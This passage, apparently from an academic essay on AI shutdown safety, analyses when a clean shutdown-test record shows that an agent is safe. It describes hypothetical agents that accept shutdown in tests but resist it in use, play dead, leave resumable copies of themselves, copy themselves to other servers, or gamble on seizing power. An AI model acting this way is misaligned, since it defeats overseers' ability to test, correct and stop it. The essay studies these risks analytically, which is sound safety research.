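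The following calculation, which isn't from any of these works, combines the two. An agent counts as safe if it will accept shutdown in real use. The calculation assumes that safe agents always pass the developers' tests and that a certain share of unsafe agents pass too. The table gives the probability that an agent that passes is safe. In one column, training produces a safe agent 1% of the time, as the count suggests for an agent with 99 rooms, and in the other it does so half the time.

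| Share of unsafe agents that pass | Training produces a safe agent 1% of the time | Training produces a safe agent 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | 1% | 50% |

If most unsafe agents pass the shutdown tests, the chance that a passing agent is safe depends almost entirely on what training usually produces. This matters much less if hardly any of them pass. An unsafe agent can pass only by accepting shutdown in the tests and resisting it in use, or by luck when there are few tests. A tight stability bound that covered every agent would rule out the first, and enough tests would rule out the second. Developers could then rely on a clean test record however rare safe agents were. Where no useful bound exists, as for current language models in most new settings, the convergence argument is a reason to trust a clean record less.

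Each side therefore depends on a further premise. The convergence argument supports the prediction that most agents will resist shutdown only if training distributes agents across goals in roughly the proportions of the count, at least for situations the tests don't cover. Brown and Young's maze experiments are some evidence against this. For the argument to support a prediction of catastrophe, agents must also want power enough to accept terrible harm, the step Thorstad finds least well supported.

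The stability argument is reassuring only if the difference between testing and use is smaller than the change the agent can tolerate without starting to seek power, and if the agent stays close to the version that developers tested. Retraining can break the second condition, as it did when researchers trained models further on harmful advice.

### What happens as agents become more capable

A more capable agent is easier to assess in one respect, because the closer it comes to the best attainable value, the fewer policies it could be following. The margin rule also allows larger changes to its rewards. In finish-or-idle with ε = 0.9, the limit is 0.03 for an agent that loses 0.3 compared with the best policy, and 0.0445 for one that loses only 0.01.

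However, a better optimiser might detect a tiny benefit from playing dead that a less accurate agent would miss, and would then always play dead instead of shutting down. It might also create new ways to play dead, such as leaving a paused copy of itself that another program could resume. An environment that had an isolated safe set for a weaker agent may therefore not have one for a stronger agent.

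An agent's new abilities can change the MDP even if the world stays the same. Suppose one action is to try copying the agent to another server. This always fails for a weak agent but succeeds half the time for a stronger one. Half of that action's transition probability has moved to a new outcome, which is an enormous change by the standards of the stability theorems. For a language model whose actions are tokens, the same improvement appears as a change in the policy, so the old test results no longer apply.

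If capable agents are better at telling tests from real use, more unsafe agents will pass. Evidence is mixed on whether larger language models separate the two more clearly, but the effect could be large. In the 1% column of the table, raising the share of unsafe agents that pass from 0.1% to 10% lowers the probability that a passing agent is safe from 91% to 9%.

Greater capability can also give an agent a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power. Suppose the utilities that random agents expect from cooperating are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and failure again leads to the worst outcome. An attempt with a 1% chance of success is then worthwhile for 1% of the agents, and one with a 60% chance is worthwhile for 60%. Gallow warns against assuming that an intelligent agent can gain power with little sacrifice, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. Becoming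 better at planning doesn't make an agent that hates harming people hate it less. Thorstad would add that capable agents should understand human values better and misgeneralise less, which would make training more likely to produce a safe agent.

These effects work against each other, and no theorem shows which is largest. But coming closer to the optimum helps only up to a point. Even a perfect optimiser in finish-or-idle can stop shutting down if its rewards change by slightly more than 0.05. An agent that keeps gaining new options can face much larger changes, so near-optimality alone doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe as its capabilities grow.
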